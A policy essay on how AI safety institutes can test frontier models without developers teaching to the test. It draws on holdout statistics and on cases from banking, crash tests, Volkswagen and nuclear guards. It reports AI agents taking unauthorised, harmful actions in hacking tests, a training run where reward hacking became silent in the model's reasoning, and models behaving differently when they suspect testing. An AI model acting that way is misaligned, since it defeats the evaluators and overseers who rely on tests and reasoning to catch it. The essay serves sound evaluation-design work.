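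Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Neither side disclosed whether the institute would get the model later, or why Anthropic had decided this.

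A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in its hacking tests. Mythos 5, the previous model, took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's hacking safeguards, so the runs didn't resemble normal use. In the company's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But Anthropic had not finished reviewing the institute's transcripts when it released Mythos 5.1, so anything it learned from them afterwards couldn't affect the release.

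The order in which governments test can also use up the time available for repairs. The White House reportedly requested that Britain wait for American testing to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quoted a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies," in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

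If a company plans to launch in four weeks and the American review takes three, the British institute has one week. That is enough for its light automated tests but leaves almost no time for a repair and a retest. One advantage of testing in sequence is that the second institute can examine a version that already includes repairs from the first, but this works only if the company delays the launch or starts testing earlier. The Straits Times reports that the administration has dropped the request, so developers can again give Britain early access.

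A staged release can allow more time for repairs. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and continued testing before the wider release. Evaluators can also start before a model is ready, since companies often reuse safeguards from one product to the next. The British institute began its 2025 work for OpenAI on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. That gave OpenAI a head start on attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

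## How detail gives the test away, and how fresh tests detect it

A developer that knows the details of a test can end up teaching to the test, so that its model scores better without a matching improvement in what the evaluator wanted to measure. This can happen without bad faith. An engineer with a list of 200 failed requests and a launch next week will probably work through the list, and a team that scores every version of a filter on the same test will probably keep the version with the best score. Tests of cars, banks and guard forces have the same weakness, but a language model can also memorise the questions.

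### How feedback spoils a test

Most directly, a developer that receives full transcripts can train its model to refuse those particular requests. It can also train on the transcripts by accident, if they end up in another team's training data. OpenAI recommends checking for such contamination by testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting to solve it.

Training on similar items can have much the same effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks chatbots by having people compare answers from two anonymous ones and vote for the better answer. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of question, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this may be real improvement,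 since Arena questions come from real users, but the researchers think access to Arena data mostly helps models fit the Arena itself. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in the Arena and had questioned how those models were treated.

A developer can also improve its result without seeing any test items, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The Arena let some companies do this and didn't require them to publish every score.

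Luck alone can make the best-scoring of many versions look safer than it is. Suppose 27 versions of a chatbot all have a true failure rate of 20%, and an evaluator tests each one on 200 requests. If their results varied independently, the lowest measured failure rate would average about 14%.

In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so luck does less to raise the best score among them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that testing 27 related versions calls for the same statistical correction as testing between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public ranking. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to be good evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even before any allowance for hidden versions,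 so that allowance could change the conclusion for only the other three.

The last route, which matters most for behaviour tests, is to train away the signs an evaluator looks for. For example, a developer could train a model until it stops writing about cheating in its reasoning, but the model might still cheat.

### How much repeated feedback can distort a score

Computer scientists have worked out how far repeated feedback can push a measured failure rate from the true one. Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from all the requests it cares about and never shows them to the developer. The true rate is the model's failure rate over all those requests, and the measured rate is its failure rate on the n items.

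For a model that the developer fixed before the draw, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two rates differ by more than some amount ε:

chance ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose that the developer gets feedback on the hidden items and uses it to change the model. One bit of feedback is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so with b bits there are 2^b possible sequences of answers. A developer that follows a fixed plan, with a response ready for each sequence, can therefore end up with at most 2^b different models. The chance that at least one of these has a misleading score is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

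chance ≤ 2^b × 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives the largest gap, with at least 95% confidence:

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln 40) ÷ 2n)

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved a general form of the counting step in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt combined the counting step with Hoeffding's inequality to analyse the public rankings in machine-learning competitions.

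The table applies the formula to 1,000 hidden items. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit. An exact score can take any of 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 failures, so it carries about 10 bits.

| Feedback on 1,000 hidden items | Total bits | Largest gap between measured and true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 points |
| Ten verdicts | 10 | 7 points |
| Ten exact scores | about 100 | 19 points |
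| 100 verdicts | 100 | 19 points |
| 1,000 verdicts | 1,000 | 59 points |

Verdicts therefore also leak information about the test, but more slowly than exact scores. If a developer can resubmit as often as it likes, it can learn as much from a hundred verdicts as from ten exact scores. An institute that wants to keep the largest gap under 10 points can give 23 verdicts or two exact scores on these items before it has to replace them.

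Written comments use up the allowance much faster. The formula reaches 100 points, and so guarantees nothing, after about 2,900 bits, which is 360 characters in a plain text file, or a short paragraph. Report sentences usually carry less information than that, but it is still safest for an evaluator to write nothing about items it intends to keep hidden. Comments on released items don't count towards the limit.

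These figures are upper bounds on the damage a developer could do with the feedback, and most developers will do far less. If a developer ignores the feedback, the gap stays within 4 points.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that could cause this damage. A competition publishes a set of yes-or-no questions and keeps the answers secret. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that get at least half right, and combines them by majority vote. Each list the attacker keeps is slightly better than chance on these questions, so the combined list is noticeably better.

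With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined list would get about 61% right. It would still get 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. The attacker needs only a verdict on whether each list reached 50%. Even this deliberate attack gains only 11 points, while the formula allows for up to 30.

Ordinary competitors seem to do much less harm. The same paper reanalysed a competition on the website Kaggle, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions to predict the quality of photographs. During the contest, the teams could see their scores on only one part of the hidden data. Those scores were no better than their scores on the rest, apart from differences that chance could explain. A company with billions of pounds depending on a launch may try harder than a Kaggle team, so I don't expect every institute to see the same result.

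Both papers also propose ways of giving feedback that reveal less. In Blum and Hardt's method, the organiser releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so the participant learns nothing from small lucky gains. The possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas under ordinary scoring it can grow with the square root.

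Dwork and colleagues have the analyst work on open data and use the hidden data only as a check. If the results on the two sets are close, their method confirms this without giving a number. If they differ, it gives a number with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) goes further and gives only yes-or-no answers. An AI institute could similarly tell a developer that its hidden results match the released ones, and give more detail only when they don't.

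### How NIST limits submissions to its face recognition tests

NIST has used the simplest of these protections for years in its tests of face recognition software. Developers send in finished software, and NIST runs it on images it keeps private. NIST doesn't supply training images, but developers can look at similar public collections, such as a sample of mugshots, to see what the test images are like.

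NIST also limits how often each developer can enter. It does this to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data" and to save computing resources, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Developers may still send only one submission every four calendar months to each of the main tracks, and NIST may change the limit at any time, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page updated in April 2025. The tests remain popular, with more than 350 algorithms in the main one-to-one matching track, according to Biometric Update.

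By the formula, a limit of three exact scores a year on 1,000 hidden items would allow a gap of up to 11 points by the end of the first year, compared with up to 43 points for weekly scores.

A limit works only if developers can't get around it by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that, under Blum and Hardt's method, the number of hidden items an organiser needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. NIST requires developers to write from an organisational email address, and its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries. NIST also publishes results under the developer's name, so the public can see if a developer enters many weak versions. Singh and colleagues want similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including a cap on private variants (they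 suggest three at a time) and a ban on withdrawing scores.

AI institutes can copy NIST's limit on retests more easily than its secrecy. NIST runs the software on its own computers and forbids it to contact any server. If NIST catches software trying, it stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it and deletes that organisation's reports. But a frontier model usually runs on the company's computers, so the evaluator has to send the company its questions. A four-month wait would be impractical for a company that needs a retest before a launch next week, so an institute could instead give each model a fixed number of retests.

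### Why behaviour findings are the riskiest to share in full

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a good example of training away a sign. It describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text a model writes while working out its answer. Evaluators often read this text to find out why a model did something.

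During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought the problem was mostly solved.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

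Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This run shows that a company can remove a sign of bad behaviour without meaning to, while the behaviour itself gets worse. It doesn't show that developers misuse the findings they receive, because it was one small run and involved no outside evaluator's report.

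This kind of damage is harder to detect than memorised answers. A model that has memorised the answer to one chemistry question will still struggle with a new one of the same difficulty, and a filter that blocks one jailbreak may still let through another. But a model that has learned not to mention its shortcuts may leave them unmentioned in every scenario, including those the developer has never seen. Fresh scenarios would then show an improvement too, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

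Google noticed the problem because it measured features of the solutions as well as the words in the reasoning. An evaluator that reports on behaviour similarly needs at least one detection method that it doesn't describe to the developer. Besides keeping most of its scenarios for later use, it could withhold its method for spotting cheating in a model's finished code.

Evaluators also can't assume that a model's reasoning is a reliable sign to begin with. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

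Withholding this much leaves the developer with less information when it tries to repair the underlying tendency. One compromise is to give the full record to a few of the company's safety researchers, on condition that they use it to diagnose the problem and keep it out of training. The institute would have to trust the company to honor that condition.

### Splitting the test in two

For capability and safeguard tests, an evaluator can share detailed findings and still find out whether the developer has fitted its model or safeguards to the test items. The evaluator randomly splits the items in half, gives the developer everything about one half, and keeps the other for the retest.

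Suppose an institute has 400 harmful requests. It releases 200 of them, with transcripts, and holds back the other 200. The chatbot fails on 20% of each half. After the developer makes repairs, the institute tests the new version on all 400.

| | Released items | Held-back items |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before the repair | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Failures after the repair | 4 of 200 (2%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
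| Improvement | 18 points | 6 points |

The chatbot now seems very safe on the released items. On the held-back items, which the developer hadn't seen, it improved by only 6 points, a third of the improvement on the released items. If the institute set a failure limit of 5%, the chatbot would pass easily on the released items, but its failure rate on the held-back items is nearly three times that limit.

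Chance could account for some of these differences. The gap between the two halves after the repair is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 17, so the institute can be fairly sure that the repair worked better on the released items. It can be less sure that the repair helped elsewhere, because treating the two held-back results as separate samples gives an improvement of 6 points, plus or minus 7, a range that includes zero.

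Comparing the results item by item may show whether the improvement is luck. If the chatbot now handles 12 of the 40 held-back requests it used to fail on, and has no new failures, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. If it now handles 36 of them but fails on 24 others that it used to handle, the improvement could easily be luck.

When the institute divides the items, it should keep requests that differ only slightly in wording in the same half. If it splits them between the halves, the developer will repair both versions at once, and the held-back result will look better than it should. The institute can also hold back some whole families of attack, to see whether a repair that works on new examples of a known weakness also works on related weaknesses.

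The institute also has to be careful about what it reports from the held-back half, because a set of only 200 items quickly becomes less reliable as results are reported. Even with no feedback, the formula allows a gap of nearly 10 points. Reporting one verdict increases this to about 10.5 points, but reporting one exact score increases it to 15. If the institute expects several retests, it could report only whether the held-back result is close to the released one, and give the exact figure after the last retest. It can then release the held-back items for the developer to learn from, and write new ones for the next model.

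This split can't detect when a developer has trained a model on a style that the released and held-back items share. In the Arena experiment, the model improved on a test set that came from the same source as its training data. Similarly, if all of an institute's items are short requests in English from a polite stranger, a model trained on that style can do well on both halves. Some of the held-back items should therefore be quite different from the released ones. They could be longer, in another language, or part of a task that an agent carries out over many steps.

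### What fresh items cost

Held-back items are fully safe only if the developer has never received them, and an institute that tested a model through the developer's systems has already sent the developer every question. A promise not to log the questions helps, but the institute usually can't check whether the developer has kept that promise. Items that the institute writes after the repair don't depend on it.

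Fresh tests take a lot of work. If an expert needs two hours to write a good chemistry question and a colleague needs one hour to check it, 200 new questions would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one person's time. A realistic hacking task could take days to build. The British institute's standard tests take one to two weeks, so it would have to write most of its fresh items in advance and keep them in reserve.

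New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones. If a chatbot fails 20% of the old items before the repair and 14% of the new ones after it, the repair may have worked, or the new items may be easier. The institute can find out by running both the old and the repaired version of the model on the new items, so it should ask the developer to keep the old version available until the retest is over.

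Software can make variants of existing tests with less effort, by rewording requests or changing the details of a task. These variants are good for detecting a narrow patch, as in OpenAI's tests of variations on known jailbreaks. They are less useful for checking a broad repair, because they test the same weakness as the originals.

An institute with a limited budget could therefore use cheap variants for most retests and save new, expert-written items for the most serious findings. It could also replace part of its question bank each year. At 200 items per model, a bank of 600 would run out after three models unless the institute wrote more.

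### Why red-teaming wears out more slowly

Much of this arithmetic doesn't apply to open-ended red-teaming, because there is no fixed list of items to protect. When testers report a jailbreak in full, they give away that jailbreak and perhaps others that exploit the same weakness, but skilled testers can still invent new attacks on the repaired system. The British institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had responded to earlier reports.

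The evaluator loses relatively little by sharing safeguard findings in detail, which is a strong reason to do so. If the developer blocks only the reported attack, a good red team will probably find a similar one within hours.

Red teams can have this problem too. Testers have habits, and a company that has read a dozen of their reports may learn to defend against their favourite methods while remaining vulnerable to others. Some teams also rely on software that generates attacks automatically. If a developer obtains that software, it can train its filters on thousands of the attacks, and the software no longer provides a fresh test. It therefore makes sense to share the successful attacks but keep the software private. For a retest, an institute could also bring in some testers who had no part in the original report.

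Red-teaming's main drawback is that its results are hard to compare. Suppose a team needs six hours to find a jailbreak before the repair and twelve hours afterwards. The safeguards may be stronger, or the team may have used its best ideas or been lucky in the first test. A fixed set of items gives a much clearer measure of change, as long as the developer hasn't seen it.

A good retest would therefore use both the reported attacks and fresh tests. The institute would first repeat the reported attacks to check whether the developer made the repair. It would then run the held-back items on the old and new versions of the model to measure how far the repair extends. Finally, it would give a red team a fixed number of hours to look for new attacks. Repeating the reported attacks takes very little time, so an institute could do it even with only one day before a launch.

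### Why evaluators need privacy as well

All of these methods work only if the evaluator can keep something from the developer. Most discussion of secrecy in AI testing is about the opposite problem, the developer's wish to protect its model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the two problems need to be solved together.

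They say a privacy problem exists whenever one side needs information that the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem exists when this is true in both directions. A developer may want to protect its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training methods and the design of its safeguards, but an evaluator may need access to some of these. The evaluator also has secrets, including its test items, its methods and how it scores results, which the developer may want in order to understand or dispute a result.

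Developers and evaluators have different reasons for secrecy. A developer whose secrets leak mainly risks losing money or a competitive advantage, although stolen weights or safeguard designs could also help attackers. If an evaluator's test items leak, its later results become less reliable, which harms everyone who depends on them, including developers who never saw the items.

Bucknall and colleagues find that current arrangements rarely protect evaluators. Their example is ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully hidden set because OpenAI operated the system that received the questions.

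The paper considers cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions. For example, the two sides could put the model and the questions on a sealed computer that releases only the results, so that the developer wouldn't see the questions and the evaluator wouldn't see the weights. But evaluators often need to read the model's answers closely, especially in red-teaming, so a machine that released only a score would best suit fixed question sets.

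The developer cannot check private tests for ambiguous or wrongly scored items, but the split test partly solves this problem. Because the institute divides the items at random, if the developer finds that 5% of the released items are faulty, roughly 5% of the hidden ones probably are too. In a serious dispute, the two sides could also let an independent expert examine the hidden items.

Evaluators also need developers to assure them that the model they retest is the one customers will get. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had no such guarantee for the models on its public ranking. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identification number, which would let an evaluator confirm that two models are the same version without learning anything about how the company built them.

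## What happens in other fields when the tested know the test

Governments have tested frontier models for only about three years, so there is little direct evidence about what developers do when they know a test in advance. Traffic police, bank regulators, car-safety testers and nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for much longer.

A company can learn about a test from a description beforehand or from findings afterwards. Most evidence from other fields is about advance descriptions, whereas the AI institutes mainly have to decide which findings to share. The difference is smaller when a tester reuses a test, because a full report on this year's test then also describes next year's.

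### Speeding drivers and announced exams

Some educators worry that high-stakes exams lead teachers to teach only what is tested. Others reply that students at least learn that material. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared the problem to deterring speeding and showed that whether it is better to reveal what will be tested depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are.

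In a simplified version of the model, a road is 100 miles long and ten police patrols each watch one mile of it. A driver who speeds on a watched mile pays a £200 fine. If the police keep the locations secret, each mile has a 10% chance of a patrol, so speeding costs £20 a mile on average. A driver who saves £15 worth of time per mile by speeding therefore obeys the limit everywhere. If the police announce the locations, the same driver slows down for ten miles and speeds on the other 90.

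Now suppose the driver saves £30 a mile by speeding. Secret patrols have no effect, because the average fine is still only £20. Announced patrols work only on the ten watched miles. In general, a driver obeys the limit on a given mile if the chance of a patrol there, multiplied by the fine, is more than the gain from speeding.

The police could also announce part of the plan, such as that all ten patrols will be on the first 60 miles, but not where. The chance of a patrol on each of those miles is then one in six, and the average fine is about £33, which is enough to deter both drivers there.

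| What the police announce | Miles obeyed if speeding saves £15 a mile | Miles obeyed if speeding saves £30 a mile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| The 60-mile stretch | 60 | 60 |
| The exact miles | 10 | 10 |

Of these three policies, full secrecy gives the most obedience only if more than 60% of drivers are of the £15 kind. Lazear concluded that a tester should concentrate incentives on people who find the right action hard. Students who find learning hard should therefore be told exactly what the exam will cover, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, similarly found that short periods of especially heavy police surveillance, at random times, can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

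The driver's gain corresponds to the money and time an AI developer saves by leaving an area of misuse unprotected, and the fine corresponds to the harm a bad result does to the company, such as a late launch or bad publicity. The British institute can't fine anyone or block a release, so this harm may be small. A reluctant developer might then ignore a fully secret test, and the institute could achieve more by naming a few areas it will examine while keeping the questions secret. Secrecy would work better with a higher penalty. If the fine were £400, both drivers would obey the limit on all 100 miles without any announcement.

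Lazear's model is about changing behaviour, but governments also test AI models to find out how dangerous they are, and announcing what will be tested makes that harder. Police patrolling ten announced miles would see no speeding, even if every driver was speeding on the other 90. The model also assumes that a driver who slows down for a patrol is driving more safely on that mile, but companies sometimes adapt a product to a test without improving what the test is meant to measure.

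### Why a hidden test can deter good behaviour too

In Lazear's example, nothing is lost if a driver is too careful, but an overly careful bank may refuse loans that would have done some good. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) accounts for this loss in a theory of bank stress tests. In these tests, a regulator uses statistical models to estimate whether each bank could survive a severe recession.

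If the regulator reveals its model, banks can game the test by buying assets whose risks the model underestimates. If it keeps the model secret, a bank may avoid assets that would benefit society, for fear of failing.

For example, suppose a bank would earn £10 million from lending to a new kind of small business. The bank thinks there is a 25% chance that the hidden model will treat these loans harshly, in which case the bank would fail the test and lose £50 million instead. On average, lending would lose the bank £5 million (0.75 × £10 million − 0.25 × £50 million), so it doesn't lend, even if the loans are sound.

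The regulator could make the test easier. If the chance of failure fell to 10%, lending would earn the bank £4 million on average, so it would lend. But an easier test also passes some banks that should have failed. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may be the better choice even when the regulator can adjust the difficulty, for instance if banks have a high appetite for risk or a shortage of capital isn't very costly. Under some conditions the best policy is a cutoff rule, where what the regulator reveals depends on whether its model falls above or below a threshold.

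The same thing could happen with AI safeguards. A developer that doesn't know how an institute separates harmful biology questions from harmless ones might block nearly all biology questions, and students and researchers would lose a useful tool. An institute can reduce this risk by explaining its criteria and giving a few examples that it doesn't plan to use in the test.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

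The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is changing its test of large banks from mostly secret to mostly public. Each year it estimates how the largest banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would hold up over nine quarters of a severe hypothetical recession. The result helps set each bank's "stress capital buffer", extra capital it must hold.

The buffer is the largest projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, plus a year of planned dividends. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The test projects that its capital ratio will fall from 12% to 9%, and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of those assets. The buffer is then 3.5%, or $35 billion. If the bank can rearrange its assets to reduce the projected fall to two percentage points, it needs $10 billion less capital, which it can lend or pay out to shareholders.

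Before 2019 the Fed gave only a general account of its stress test models. It then began to publish some information about their structure and main variables. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) also describes its disclosures of how the models treat hypothetical portfolios of loans. In October 2025 the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients for its 21 component models, where applicable, along with their assumptions and limitations. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also proposes publishing the board's scenarios for comment every year and answering substantive comments before making any material change to the models.

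The Fed expects outside comments to improve the models, and it expects banks to plan better when they understand what determines their buffers. It also expects confidence in the test's fairness to grow and investors to judge a bank's risks more accurately. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complained that the old test had limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

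Banking groups had sued the Fed in December 2024 to force such a change. In a statement reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they blamed flaws in the hidden models for volatile capital requirements and more expensive credit. Banks gain from lower requirements, so they have an interest in this argument. But Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* makes a similar point with data from the 2008 crisis. Outsiders can't check the regulators' models, so little is known about how accurate they are, and inaccurate models may lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places.

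Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would buy riskier assets whose danger the Fed's models underestimate, make their balance sheets look better for the test, and use temporary hedges that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk management and focus on the Fed's models. If many banks then bought the same favourably treated assets, the test itself would create a new risk to the financial system.

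Barr also expected banks to use their comments to object to features that raise their requirements, and to keep quiet about those that underestimate risk. An AI institute that asks developers to comment on its scoring could have the same problem. A developer has good reason to report a harmless reply that the institute scored as a failure, but less reason to report a harmful one that the institute missed.

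Barr's most concrete figure was about $115 billion, the amount by which changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test. This is an estimate of how much more lenient the changed models were, not of gaming. The Fed said changes to its revenue model would largely offset the difference, though Barr doubted this would last. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much.

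The board adopted the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed (Federal Reserve voting record, 2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will also average results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

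There is no good evidence yet on how much banks will game the public models. In the June 2026 test, the first after the Fed published the models, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). This is weak evidence of gaming, because Barr had already described the proposed scenario as unusually mild, and the Fed had frozen capital buffers until 2027, so a better score gained a bank little. The first results that affect buffers will be more informative.

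### Keeping some protection after disclosure

The timing of disclosure matters as well as its content. Under the old rules, the Fed tested each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 31 December and announced the scenarios by 15 February, so banks learned what the recession would look like too late to rearrange most of their assets for it.

The 2026 scenarios came out in draft in October 2025, more than two months before the December date. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the final versions were substantially similar. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reported that one governor acknowledged early publication could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought the freeze on buffers reduced the risk that year.

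For later years, the Fed proposed to move the balance-sheet date to 30 September. If it keeps publishing draft scenarios in October, banks will again see the scenarios only after their balance sheets are fixed. They will still know the models, so they can favour certain assets all year, but they can't adjust their balance sheets to suit that year's scenario.

An AI institute could use the same order, describing the test in detail only after the developer has submitted a fixed version of the model. The developer could question the method before the results arrive, but could no longer tune the tested version. This would protect only one test, so the institute would need new test items for the next model.

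The Fed has also kept a part of the test for the largest trading banks that is harder to prepare for. It applies a sudden market shock to their trading positions as they stood on a date that changes every year, and it proposed to widen the range of possible dates. According to 鲍's article, the final rules give these banks two sets of market shocks a year and count the one that causes the larger loss. A temporary hedge against one set is less useful if the other determines the result.

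Regulators can also look beyond the test for signs of gaming. Fed examiners, for example, may inspect a bank's books throughout the year. AI institutes have no comparable right to see how a company trained its model, so they must rely more on keeping test items secret.

*Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr wanted to stop setting banks' capital levels directly from stress test results, which would reduce the incentive to game the test. This change might make disclosure safer, but a test with no consequences also gives a bank less reason to improve.

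### Cars that protected only the driver

American crash tests show what can happen when manufacturers know which part of a product the tester will examine. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, introduced its "small overlap" test in 2012. In this test, only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, at 40 miles an hour, so the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash. The IIHS tested the driver's side because a car always has a driver but doesn't always have a front passenger.

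The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers made structural changes to 97 vehicles in response to the test, and that almost three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

In 2016 the IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good rating. Three of the others were acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

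Visual inspection would have missed the problem in some of the cars. The IIHS (2016) found visible reinforcement on only the driver's side of two models, the Toyota RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, but some of the others looked the same on both sides and still performed differently. An evaluator who inspected the design of an AI safeguard without attacking it might similarly miss a weakness.

The manufacturers could produce this result without cheating, because they knew which side would be tested and spent their money there, much as Lazear's drivers slow down for announced patrols. The improvement on the driver's side was real, so the announced test did protect people, but it gave buyers no reliable information about protection in the passenger's seat.

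The IIHS introduced a passenger-side crash test in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. The groups were small and included different models, so these figures don't measure the new test's effect precisely, but they suggest that manufacturers could protect the passenger once they had a reason to.

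The original gap arose because manufacturers knew the test in advance. They then learned about the other side from the 2016 results, and the new rating gave them a reason to act.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen used its advance knowledge of the US emissions test to cheat. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published the test in detail, including the car's speed at each moment. In a notice of violation in September 2015, the EPA alleged that software in about 482,000 Volkswagen diesel cars recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The full emissions controls operated during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

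Unlike the SUVs, these cars gained almost nothing on the road from being ready for the test. An evaluator can't use the test score to tell the two cases apart, because a car that is always clean gets the same result as one that is clean only when tested. Language models raise a similar problem, since a model may behave differently when its reasoning shows that it suspects a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

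A week after the notice, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test their cars under other driving conditions. Christopher Grundler, who ran its transportation office, told reporters that the agency would not describe the new tests to manufacturers because they didn't need to know. Less than six weeks later, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using similar software in larger diesel engines, whose emissions were up to nine times the limit. The agency alleged that the software began to leave its low-emissions mode one second after the initial phases of the standard test would have ended. A longer or different test could therefore expose it.

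The case also shows how a company can misuse findings it receives after a test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured high emissions from two Volkswagen models on the road. The company blamed technical problems and, that December, recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator then retested cars and found that the update helped only slightly. Volkswagen admitted to the test-detecting software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

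According to the US Justice Department's account of Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, employees knew that a software update from about 2014 made cars switch off their emissions controls more quickly outside a test. They told regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars. An institute that took the company's word would have recorded the repair as successful. California learned that it wasn't by testing the cars again, and Volkswagen explained itself because regulators could keep its new models off the market.

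### Guards who saw the attack plans

At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, secrecy about a test failed. The site stores highly enriched uranium, and its guards regularly defend it in exercises against mock attackers. In June 2003 the guards won all four scenarios in one exercise, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

In *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (January 2004), the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two members of a guard force had been able to look at the simulations of all four attacks shortly before a performance test. The inspector general judged the results tainted and unreliable.

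Current and former guards also described earlier exercises, some going back to the 1980s. They said guards had sometimes learned which building the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion. They also said managers had swapped in the best-prepared guards, and some guards had tampered with the laser equipment that recorded hits. The inspector general relied on their recollections for much of this, so it is hard to say how common the practices were.

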